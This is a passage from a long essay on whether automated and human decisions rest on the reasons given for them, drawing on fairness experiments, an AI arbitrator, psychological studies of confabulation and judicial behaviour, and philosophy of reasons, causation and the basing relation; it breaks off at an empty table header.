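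Some participants saw a letter with a human signature, which showed that an official had decided. Others saw a letter stating that the process was fully automated. The letters also gave one of five levels of reasons. In the daycare case, the first version only refused the place. The second added that the allocation was based on "the applicable regulations", and the third described the general criteria. The last two added a reason specific to the mother's case, either that the centres she had chosen were full or that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

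The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the rating, in points, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Criteria, and what would have changed the outcome | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Criteria, and what caused the outcome | 0.82 | 1.22 |

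People rated human decisions as fairer overall, but reasons about the individual case helped automated decisions more than human ones. The gap between the ratings was about 0.2 points when the letter gave such reasons, compared with more than 0.47 for any of the other letters. The remaining difference was statistically significant in the daycare case but not in the asylum or university cases.

Henning and Langenbach set out to measure only how fair a decision seems, which is different from whether it is justified. In the first row of the table, for example, a bare mention of regulations raised the ratings even though it gave the mother no information about her application. When a human official decided the university case, participants rated such a mention about as highly as reasons specific to the student.

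The participants also had no way of knowing whether the reasons were true. No real system had made the decisions, and the researchers wrote the letters themselves. Participants would presumably have given the same ratings even if the daycare centres had had plenty of room. An office could therefore make its refusals seem fairer without making any of them more accurate. Babic and Cohen call explanations meant to placate people "a kind of moral sedative". Perceived fairness still matters to governments, because people are more willing to obey decisions they think are fair. But a wrongly refused claimant is worse off if a well-written letter persuades her not to appeal.

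### An AI arbitrator

Volokh suggested trying AI judges first in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes that the parties submit entirely on paper. The software analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final award.

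This division of work could satisfy both sides of the debate. If the arbitrator examines the evidence and accepts the draft's reasons, the award rests on her judgment, as it would if a junior lawyer had written the first version. Unlike a benefits claimant, the parties have also consented to the method, which gives them a further reason to accept the result.

If the arbitrator only skims the draft and signs it, her signature adds very little. The award may have good supporting reasons, but no person decided the case on the basis of them, though the model may have. Ebrahimi Afrouzi fears this kind of review, and fluent drafts make it more tempting. The signed award would look the same if she had reviewed the draft carefully, so the association could learn more by giving arbitrators practice files with a deliberate mistake in the draft, such as a misread payment clause, and counting how many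 of them correct it.

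## The view that human reasons are no better

An arbitrator who studies a draft award, agrees with it and signs it may still be wrong about what persuaded her. She may believe that the payment clause decided the matter when she was in fact swayed by her dislike of the contractor. Psychologists have found many situations in which people sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their choices. Defenders of machine decisions use this research to argue that critics have been comparing machines with an idealized picture of how people decide.

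### The double-standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) accept that people should have a right to some explanation of automated decisions, but they object to demands for a kind of explanation that no human official could give. They criticise, for example, a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which opposed using any AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could explain its decisions fully. The committee recognised that this might delay the use of neural networks.

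Human officials usually explain their decisions only briefly. A sentencing judge may say how much weight she gave to each factor, but she cannot say how her brain arrived at those weights. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed young applicant than for an unshaven one. They also cite a review of psychological research that concluded that prejudicial publicity before a trial affects judges about as much as it affects jurors. Appeals correct only some of these errors, because higher courts often have to give permission for an appeal and are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest.

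Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of machine decisions should resemble the ones people already accept from each other. These explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. For most purposes, it is enough to say that Mary stayed at home on a Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. An account of her neurons would not help. For a machine, the equivalent might be a list of the factors that counted for and against an applicant, or a statement of what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have paid less if she had driven less at night.

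On this view, the standard of transparency should depend on how much is at stake, whoever or whatever is deciding. One objection is that a single program can affect millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court can too, and that both should then meet the higher standard. Another objection is that nobody can punish a program for its mistakes. They reply that people need the threat of punishment because they have motives that lead them astray, and a program has no such motives. They allow an exception if machines could become much more accurate and less biased than people. Regulators would then probably be right to hold machines to a higher standard, since there would otherwise be little point in adopting the machines.

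Most people's attitudes seem to fit this diagnosis. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. But a standard can be right even if many people hold it for a bad reason.

The argument also works better for explanations than for justifications. Listing the postcode classifier's weights would easily meet Zerilli and colleagues' standard. The claimant would then know at least as much about the classifier's decision as she usually knows about a clerk's, but the list would not justify refusing her.

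### What parity would establish

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, demanding more transparency from them is a mistake. The second premise assumes that human decisions are already good enough.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi attacks that assumption. He says the argument "proves too much", because if human judges' reasons were all inventions, human rulings would lack a proper basis too. That would be a crisis for the courts, but it would not show that machines should replace judges. Even if human reasons are no better than those of machines, one could conclude either that machines may decide or that neither people nor machines can justify their decisions.

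A defender of machines can answer that somebody has to decide benefits claims, and if neither clerks nor models decide on the basis of reasons, an office might as well choose whichever makes fewer mistakes. This is a sensible practical argument, and the charge of proving too much does not defeat it. But the office would still be choosing the better of two defective options. On this view, many decisions by clerks and models are supported but none are well-founded, and most people want much more than that from a court.

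Ebrahimi Afrouzi also denies that human and AI judges are on a par. He admits that an observer who reads identical opinions from the two cannot tell which judge was moved by the reasons given. But he says we know that the AI judge was not, while we can only suspect this of the human judge. He thinks doubts about human reasoning should make people humble, and might support a strong case against the death penalty, but should not make people give up on reasons altogether. He argues that experience shows people can easily tell much better outcomes from much worse ones, even in advance.

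That last point is too weak for his argument. Being able to recognise a better outcome is a kind of accuracy, and he has already granted the machine perfect accuracy. He needs evidence from psychology that the reasons in human opinions at least sometimes produce the rulings.

The evidence is easy to misread because people can be wrong about their reasons in more than one way. Suppose the clerk refuses a claimant because she has £18,000, and a month later tells a colleague it was because she had missed an interview. His explanation is false, but his decision was well-founded. Now suppose he refused her because he disliked her accent, and then noticed the £18,000. He still cites the £18,000 in his letter, although it played no part in his decision. The parity argument needs many cases of the second kind, but much of the research on poor self-knowledge could equally involve the first.

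### Why machines might still need a higher standard

Some replies accept that human reasoning is opaque and deny that machines should therefore get the same treatment.

One objection is that repairing a system can require more detail than explanations of human decisions usually give. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed, killing 189 people. An automatic system had pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. An explanation at the level Zerilli and colleagues recommend would say that the system "believed" the nose was too high. That would be accurate, but investigators also needed to know that the design allowed a single sensor to trigger the system. Engineers can inspect and change a program in ways they can't with a brain, so it seems reasonable to expect a fuller explanation of a program's decisions.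 Another difficulty is that a large network may rely on a combination of inputs that doesn't match any human concept, in which case a readable list of familiar factors would only be an approximation.

Hill argues that human opacity is stable and much the same from one person to the next, and that people have had a long time to learn how others go wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so he thinks their hidden processes may produce harms that no human process would. His extreme example is the fear that an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips, which no human official will ever decide to do. His more ordinary example is discrimination. He expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas an algorithm may discriminate in new ways that are also hidden by new means.

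*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that people's knowledge of social norms helps them understand decisions that the decision-maker cannot explain. If a benefits office sets its clerks a target for refusals, a claimant can make a good guess about what went wrong, even if the clerk sincerely denies that the target influenced him. The claimant has no similar background knowledge about a neural network.

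These are good reasons to examine machines more closely, but they mainly concern safety and detecting errors. They would be much weaker if a model had been in use for decades and everyone knew how it behaved, as Hill more or less concedes. They do not show that the clerk's refusal rests on reasons and the machine's does not.

### Institutions and commitments

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objects that the parity argument is about individual minds and leaves out the institutions around them. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) summarises Maclure's view that judicial norms and social checks may make up for the limitations of individual reasoners. A trial judge may dislike a defendant, but she has to write an opinion that the defendant's lawyers can challenge, and an appeal court can reverse her ruling. If she cannot find a respectable legal ground, her dislike may never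 lead to a ruling against the defendant, and the reasons then affect the decision, as they do when a judge has to abandon a hunch.

Zerilli and colleagues' points about appeals limit this reply. An appeal court can correct a misreading of a statute fairly easily, but it can do much less about a trial judge who disbelieved a witness because of his clothes. An office could also place similar checks on a model by publishing its reasons, letting claimants contest them and having people overturn bad decisions. Maclure's argument therefore supports having such institutions more clearly than it supports having a human make the decisions they check.

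Peters thinks that Maclure concedes too much by treating unaided individuals as no more transparent than machines. He points out that giving a reason is often partly a commitment. Suppose a manager says she rejected a job applicant for lack of experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Knowing this, she will tend to apply the reason in later cases, even if it was not why she rejected the first applicant. Philosophers call it *mindshaping* when people make their descriptions of themselves true by acting in line with them.

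Explanation tools such as LIME have no such effect. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a separate tool that reports age as the reason because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The report would not make the system start using age, so the report would stay wrong until a programmer noticed. A human official who gave age as her reason might begin to rely on it.

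This has some experimental support. Peters cites studies in which researchers tricked people into defending a choice they had not made. When the same people chose again later, they tended to pick the option they had defended. In another study, Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their political opinions. A week later, those people still held the altered opinions, especially if they had given reasons for them.

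Peters claims only that mindshaping sometimes makes human explanations more transparent, and the claim covers only decisions made after the explanation is given. It does not help the first applicant, because the manager's reason began to guide her decisions only after she had rejected him. Mindshaping can also entrench a mistake. If a clerk invents a bad reason for one refusal and then feels bound to apply it consistently, he makes worse decisions even though the reasons he gives now describe more faithfully how he decides.

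The contrast between people and machines was also sharper for the tools Peters had in mind than it is for language models. An office could save a language model's rationales and give them to the model with later files, much as courts keep and consult precedents. Tests would be needed to show whether the rationales actually guide the model.

### Experiments in which people give the wrong reasons

The classic source for the parity argument is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied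 that it could have influenced them.

In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when the researchers asked for a brand of detergent. Across several such pairs, learning the words raised the rate of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the words they had learned, and instead gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand or the one their mother used.

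Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When people explain themselves, they usually infer a plausible cause from general knowledge, as an observer would. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

The two experiments show slightly different things. The stockings did not differ in quality, so a superior knit cannot have been why people chose the right-hand pair. But students who said they named Tide because it was well known may have been partly right. Some students named Tide without any prompt, and the prompt may only have added to the effect of the brand's fame. Finding a cause that people failed to mention does not show that the reasons they gave had no effect.

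In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph of the other face and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of these trials. Counting suspicions they voiced later, they detected at most 26% of the switches. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers found that explanations given after a switch were about as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of genuine choices.

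This effect, called *choice blindness*, also extends to moral opinions. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey with 12 moral statements. One was that governments should not be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. As participants turned the pages, a hidden patch of paper came away and reversed the meaning of two statements, leaving the original ratings in place. The researchers then asked participants to explain some of their answers. 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion on at least one.

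This should worry courts and benefits offices, because it shows that people can defend a verdict they never reached as fluently as one they did. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence of someone's actual reasons. But the experiments provide less evidence about how participants made their original choices. A participant may have picked the first face because of its smile, forgotten the smile a few seconds later, and then described whatever photograph was in front of her. The smile would still have led her to choose the face, and the experiment would have shown only a failure of memory or attention.

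### Experiments in which people know their reasons

In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions and concluded that researchers had exaggerated it. They proposed several conditions for a fair test of awareness, including that researchers ask about the influence soon after the decision, before people forget, and that they ask about what actually produced the choice.

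The stockings experiment may have been an unfair test of the shoppers under the second condition. Newell and Shanks suggest that people examined the pairs from left to right and switched their preference to each new pair that seemed no worse than the last. Comparisons of quality would then have been the direct cause of their choice, and position would have mattered only because it determined which pair came last. In that case, the shoppers were right to say they had judged by quality and to deny that they had chosen by position. They would still have been wrong if they thought the winning pair was better made.

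Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces but added a trained interviewer for some of the choices. She helped participants return to the moment of choosing and describe, step by step, what they had looked at and felt, but she did not suggest reasons. After this help, participants detected the switch in 80% of cases.

The researchers take this to mean that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware through a particular kind of effort. A more cautious reading is that a long conversation about a face makes it easier to remember. Either way, people can do better than they did in the original experiment. Few officials get an hour with a trained interviewer after each decision, though a clerk who takes notes while reading a file does something a little similar.

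The most direct test comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), who ran five studies with 1,144 people in total for *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In the main task, each participant made 100 choices between pairs of options, such as two homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and the researchers varied these features from choice to choice. Participants then reported how much weight they thought they had given each feature.

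Because the researchers controlled the features, they could estimate from the 100 choices how much each feature had affected a participant's decisions. They then compared these estimates with the weights the participant reported. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The table gives the average correlation.

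| Choices | All participants | Without people who used only one feature | Each person's top three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The second column of figures matters because about half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature and could easily get a perfect score by naming it. Morris and colleagues found that the other participants were still fairly accurate. The third column shows that people were not just correctly reporting which features they had ignored.

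People knew less about *how* they had combined the features. Some had weighed everything together, while others had used shortcuts such as looking only at what mattered most to them. Those who used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who did not, so their reports were better than chance but far from reliable.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that an outsider who sees a person's choices can judge how much weight the person gave each factor as accurately as the person can. To test this, the researchers showed other people a participant's choices and paid them to guess the weights accurately. The participants still described their own weights more accurately than these observers did, and more accurately than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

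These results count heavily against the claim that people generally invent their reasons, but they have limits. Participants made the same kind of choice 100 times and reported on it straight afterwards, with a list of the relevant features in front of them. Nothing on the list was embarrassing, whereas a clerk who treats claimants with foreign names more harshly may not know it, or may know it and not say so. Accuracy was also clearly lower for films than for homes, and the film choices had real consequences, since participants had to watch a trailer for a film they had picked.

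### Thirty-one federal judges

None of these experiments involved officials who have to write down their reasons. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested such officials in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, adapted from a real case before an international tribunal. The judges received briefs and other legal materials and had to explain their decisions in writing.

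The researchers gave each judge one of four versions of the case. An earlier decision either supported the lower court's ruling or weighed against it, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic in ways that were irrelevant to the legal question. Law professors who were given a description of the experiment predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

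The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the defendant's character had a large one. Yet the judges wrote about precedent and policy in their reasons and did not mention the defendant's character.

This is stronger evidence for the parity argument than the stocking experiments, because the judges were experienced, had time, and had to give reasons. As a group, they gave reasons that left out what influenced them and cited something that apparently did not, yet an appeal court reading any one of their opinions would have seen nothing wrong.

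But the experiment had only 31 judges, about eight for each of the four versions, so a moderate effect of precedent could have gone unnoticed. The precedent was also deliberately weak, and a binding decision from a higher court might have had more influence.

It is also impossible to say *which* judges gave unfaithful reasons, and many may have decided on good grounds even if the effect on the group is large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of judges would uphold a conviction if the defendant were unsympathetic and 50% would if the defendant were sympathetic. The defendant's character then changes the result for at least 30% of judges. As many as 70% might have ruled the same way in either case, for exactly the reasons they gave.

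In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues later gave a similar case to 299 judges from seven countries and could again barely detect any effect of precedent. In *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought* (2024), Daniel Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy for one of the parties did. So sympathy does not always influence judges, but the law's influence was hard to detect in all three experiments.

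*Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychology to argue that the main strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning, and that this results naturally from the mental processes that allow people to make complex decisions at all. Judicial opinions are ideal training material for AI, so a model that imitates judges may learn to write the same sort of confident rationales.

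### The same appeal before GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not, whereas the opposite was true of the judges. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge, but none worked. They call it a "formalist" judge.

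In this case, precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions but had no detectable effect on the judges'. This difference goes beyond parity because it favours the machine. It also raises a difficulty for the view that AI systems cannot decide on a normative basis. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that the model had merely learned that courts tend to follow precedents, but the judges' decisions did not show even that much sensitivity to the precedent.

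Still, this is one case and one model, and the model is more than two years old. A newer one might behave differently. Running GPT-4o many times is also like asking the same judge again, so its consistency is less informative than agreement among separate people would be. And it isn't obvious that the model's rulings were better, because the precedent was weak and an experienced judge might reasonably decline to follow it. But she could not defend declining to follow it only when she liked the defendant, and then leaving this out of her opinion.

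The students, who were also human, followed the precedent, so the way human minds work cannot alone explain the judges' behaviour. Judges may learn with experience that weak precedents leave them free to do what they think is just. If so, their opinions would be least faithful to their actual reasons in cases where the law gives them the most discretion.

### The hungry judges

People who doubt judicial reasoning often cite a study of Israeli parole hearings. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges. Prisoners succeeded about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the judges took a meal break. No judge would give hunger as a reason for a ruling, so the study seems to be a clear example of a hidden cause. It is still a standard example, and Waltermann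 (2023) devotes a section to hungry judges in *The Dual Challenge from AI and the Cognitive Sciences for Law*.

Unlike Spamann and Klöhn, these researchers did not assign anything at random, and the order of the cases may explain much of the pattern. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session, and that such prisoners succeed less often whatever the time of day. Andreas Glöckner (2016) pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would produce a drop in favourable rulings at the end of the session without being any harsher. His simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect. Hunger may influence judges somewhat, but this study is weak evidence that it can outweigh the law.

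### When human reasons are idle

There is no general rate at which people's stated reasons turn out to have played no part in their decisions, and the experiments could not provide one, because researchers chose the situations to be hard or easy. People choosing among identical stockings had no real difference to find, while people choosing between two homes had several, all clearly labelled.

The results fit together reasonably well if people know more about their strong reasons than their weak ones. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*, whose title states its main finding, notes that people have reasonable access to what drives their decisions in some experiments and invent explanations in others. A person who only slightly prefers one face has little to remember about why. If asked to explain her choice, she may have to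 make something up, and she may feel no less certain.

Three further conditions seem to make idle reasons more likely. The first is delay, since people forget what moved them, though this affects their account of the decision more than the decision itself. The second is a real influence that people would not recognise as a reason or would be ashamed to mention, such as the order of the options or sympathy for a defendant. The third is that the official reasons leave the outcome open. When there are respectable arguments on both sides, a judge can reach the result she prefers and find an argument for it afterwards, perhaps without noticing.

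The savings limit meets none of these conditions. The guidance specifies the relevant fact, the clerk looks it up just before he decides, and there is no reasonable argument for paying someone who has £18,000. It would be surprising if the reason he gives often played no part in his decision.

But suppose the same clerk has to decide whether a claimant is telling the truth about when her partner moved out. He has two conflicting statements and no documents. He meets her for twenty minutes, then writes that her account was "not credible because of inconsistencies". Most people's accounts contain some inconsistencies, and he might have overlooked hers if he had liked her more. His letter is no better evidence of how he decided than a language model's explanation would be of how the model decided.

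## Must a reason cause a decision in order to justify it?

Suppose the claimant did contradict herself about when her partner moved out, badly enough to support a refusal. The clerk's letter then states a good reason. If the clerk refused her only because he disliked her, the refusal is supported but not well-founded. Volokh would judge the refusal by the letter, while Ebrahimi Afrouzi would want to know what it was based on. To choose between them, we need to know what it is to decide *on the basis of* a reason, and whether the reason has to be one of the decision's causes.

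### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers thought that reasons for action could not cause anything. They held that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, did not mention a cause. On their view, a reason explains an action by making sense of it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson overturned this consensus in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

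Davidson's argument concerns people who have more than one reason for what they do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get either from Gus the Barber. Suppose he goes to Gus only because he wants the haircut. Both desires, with the matching beliefs, make sense of the trip, so something else must distinguish the reason he acted on. Davidson's answer is that only the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go.

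A clerk can be in Larry's position. He knows the claimant has £18,000, which is over the limit, and he also dislikes her accent. Either could lead him to refuse her, but he will mention only the money in his letter. On Davidson's view, the money was his reason only if it caused the refusal.

A. I. Melden made the best-known argument on the other side. A cause and its effect must be separate things, but nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn unless they mean to signal one. Melden concluded that the intention is too closely tied to the action to be its cause. Davidson replied that this confuses events with the words we use for them. Nothing counts as a sunburn unless the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are separate things.

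This reply shows that reasons could be causes, but not that they are. Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that the main argument for the causal view is the lack of a real alternative. Davidson's opponents said that a reason fits an action into a pattern, but they did not explain the word "because" in "he did it because of that reason". The strength of the argument therefore depends on how weak his opponents' answers are.

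### Answers that do without causes

Elizabeth Anscombe had already published the most important rival account in *Intention* (1957), which connects reasons with a special sense of the question "Why?". In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps the water to fill a house's tank, and fills the tank to poison the people who live there. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is doing, and he knows the answers without having to observe himself. According to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011), Davidson holds that beliefs and desires cause a bodily movement, which causes further events in the world, while Anscombe holds that acting is the direct exercise of a power to move.

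Her account suits the ordinary clerk. When he looks up the limit and refuses the claim, refusing it *is* applying the limit, and it seems artificial to look for an inner event that caused the refusal. But the clerk who has two possible reasons is harder for her to explain. If he says he refused the claimant because of her savings, something more than his certainty has to make this true. The federal judges who wrote about precedent may all have been sincere, even though the defendant's character had influenced them as a group.

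Davidson has the opposite difficulty. If reasons are causes, it is puzzling how people can normally know their own reasons without looking for evidence. Speaks thinks Davidson never explained this. The psychological experiments make the problem less damaging, since they suggest that people sometimes don't know their own reasons.

Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon (2016) meet Davidson's challenge more directly. They consider Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. She would not have eaten it if it had been unhealthy, but she would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious. So she ate it because it was healthy. Löhrer and Sehon hold that these facts depend on the purpose of her action and not on causal relations between her mind and her movements.

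This last disagreement has little practical effect for a benefits office. To find out whether the savings were the clerk's reason, both sides would ask what he would have done if the claimant had had less money. A reason that passes this test is causally efficacious in the sense used here, even if some philosophers would not call it that. Löhrer and Sehon's position therefore does not support defending a decision with a rationale that made no difference to it.

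The test needs care when either of two reasons would have been enough. Suppose the claimant has £18,000 in savings and has moved abroad, which also disqualifies her. The clerk checks her savings first, refuses her and stops reading. If her savings had been £10,000, he would have read on and refused her for having moved. Her savings were still his reason, although changing them alone would not have changed the result. A tester would have to remove the other ground as well before concluding that the savings played no part in the decision. The same applies to tests of models.

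### The right cause working in the wrong way

A reason can cause an action without being the reason for which someone acts. Davidson gave the standard example. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. This thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused him to drop the man, but he did not drop him for that reason, because the drop was not intentional. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

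Deviance can also occur later in the causal chain, after the person has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but he did not kill his enemy intentionally, because the death did not happen the way he planned.

The same thing can happen in a benefits office. A claimant's savings of £18,000 might remind the clerk of his own debts and lead him to refuse her claim out of spite. If she had had £10,000, he would have felt no spite and paid her. Or suppose an old program stores savings in a field that cannot hold a number above 16,383. Entering 18,000 crashes the program, and a safety setting refuses every claim that crashes it. This program would refuse the claimant at £18,000 and pay her at £10,000, exactly as the rule requires. It would make mistakes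 only for people with savings between £16,000 and £16,383. Her savings cause the refusal, but the savings limit plays no part in it.

The encyclopedia's entry on action describes several attempts to exclude such chains. One counts only the immediate cause of the action, such as forming an intention. Harry Frankfurt's proposal requires the cause to keep guiding the action while it happens. A third requires the action to be sensitive to changes in the circumstances. The climber's hands would have loosened the same way if the rope had been stickier, whereas someone deliberately letting go would have adjusted.

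Sensitivity is the easiest of these to test in an office. If the government raised the limit to £20,000, the resentful clerk and the overflowing program would both keep refusing people with £18,000. Changing the rule therefore reveals a fault in both that changing the claimant's savings to £10,000 would not. So showing that a stated fact made a difference is not enough to show that the decision rests on it as a reason.

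Davidson doubted that anyone could give a complete account of the right kind of causation. This limits what critics of machines can claim. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could argue that the savings always cause a model's refusal in a deviant way, because they do so through learned correlations. But he would need an account of the right kind of causation that covers clerks' decisions and rules out models', and philosophers have not agreed on an account even for people.

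### Basing a belief on a reason

The same problem arises for beliefs, as with Alfred, who believed something because he liked the sound of the sentence. Philosophers call the link he lacked the *basing relation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, it holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason.

The most common accounts of basing a belief on a reason are causal. It may be enough that the reason now sustains the belief, even if something else produced it. On some causal accounts, the person need not be aware of the reason. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* discusses customers who come to believe that a bar sells hot pretzels because of subliminal messages they never notice. If their belief can be based on those messages, a machine might base a decision on something without being conscious of it.

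Causal accounts of belief also face deviant chains. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause this belief but is not evidence for it. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which means that the conclusion of a long argument does not rest on its earliest premises. Ru Ye says that the reason must have its effect because the person believes that it supports the conclusion. John Turri says that the reason's causing the belief must manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain way. His account seems the easiest to extend to machines. A model might have a stable disposition to treat savings above a stated limit as a ground for refusal, and a refusal caused by an overflowing field would not manifest that disposition.

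*Doxastic* accounts (from the Greek for "belief") drop the causal requirement. On these accounts, roughly, to believe something for a reason, a person need only believe that the reason is a good one. One objection is that young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any idea of what a good reason is. Another uses the example of Ezekiel, who accepts whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel agrees. It would be strange if his agreeing meant that all his other beliefs were now based on his belief in God.

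Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists two more options. On a *dispositional* account, a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason. On another account, whether a belief rests on a reason depends on what the person would say if asked to defend the belief.

### Lehrer's superstitious lawyer

Keith Lehrer published the most famous objection to causal accounts in 1971. In his example, the evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven of eight horrible murders, and everyone assumes he also committed the eighth. The lawyer believes his client is innocent of the eighth because of a reading of fortune-telling cards, in which he has absolute faith. He then goes back to the evidence, finds a long, complicated line of reasoning that proves he is right, and sees that it is sound. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like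 everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been caught. The reasoning alone could never overcome this wish, so he stays convinced only because of his faith in the cards.

Lehrer thinks the reasoning gives the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent. If knowledge requires a belief to rest on a good reason, the lawyer's belief must rest on the proof, even though the proof does not cause it. Alvin Goldman disagrees. To the extent that he can clearly imagine someone who believes only because of the cards, it seems wrong to him to say that this person knows, or even has a justified belief.

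Marshall Swain tried to agree with Lehrer while keeping a link to causation. On his *counterfactual* account, a belief can rest on a reason that did not cause it but would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Swain asks us to suppose that the lawyer had no faith in the cards but still believed his client was innocent. He must then have lacked the wish to attribute all eight murders to one killer, since that wish would have stopped him believing. Without it, the proof would have convinced him, so Swain concludes that the belief rests on the proof.

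Joseph Tolliver objected that Swain's account counts some beliefs as based on reasons they don't rest on. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. She could also have worked out the length from the time. On Swain's account, her belief about the length therefore seems to rest on her belief about the time, even though she measured the length with a ruler. Tolliver's own account is doxastic, and it also supports Lehrer's view of the lawyer.

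Lehrer's verdict may appeal to readers partly because the proof is so good. The lawyer can show it to a jury, and any juror who follows it will have a well-founded belief. But that doesn't make the lawyer's own belief well founded. Given the same evidence, he would have believed his client guilty if the cards had indicated guilt. The example is also psychologically odd, because he fully recognises the proof as a proof, yet it cannot convince him. Readers who feel that he knows may be imagining that the proof persuades him at least a little.

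If he became a judge, he might acquit a defendant because of the cards and write an opinion that proves the defendant's innocence. Most people would probably let the acquittal stand because of that proof. But they would also want the judge removed, because he would use the cards to decide the next case too.

### The accounts applied to the savings limit

These accounts concern beliefs, and it is disputed whether machines have any. The table therefore applies the accounts to decisions, and treats the information in a claimant's file as a reason that the system possesses. The claimant has £18,000 in savings in every case. The two language models print the same paragraph about her savings but differ in the last two columns.

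| For the refusal to rest on her savings | Clerk | Postcode classifier | Model that would pay her at £10,000 | Model that would refuse her anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
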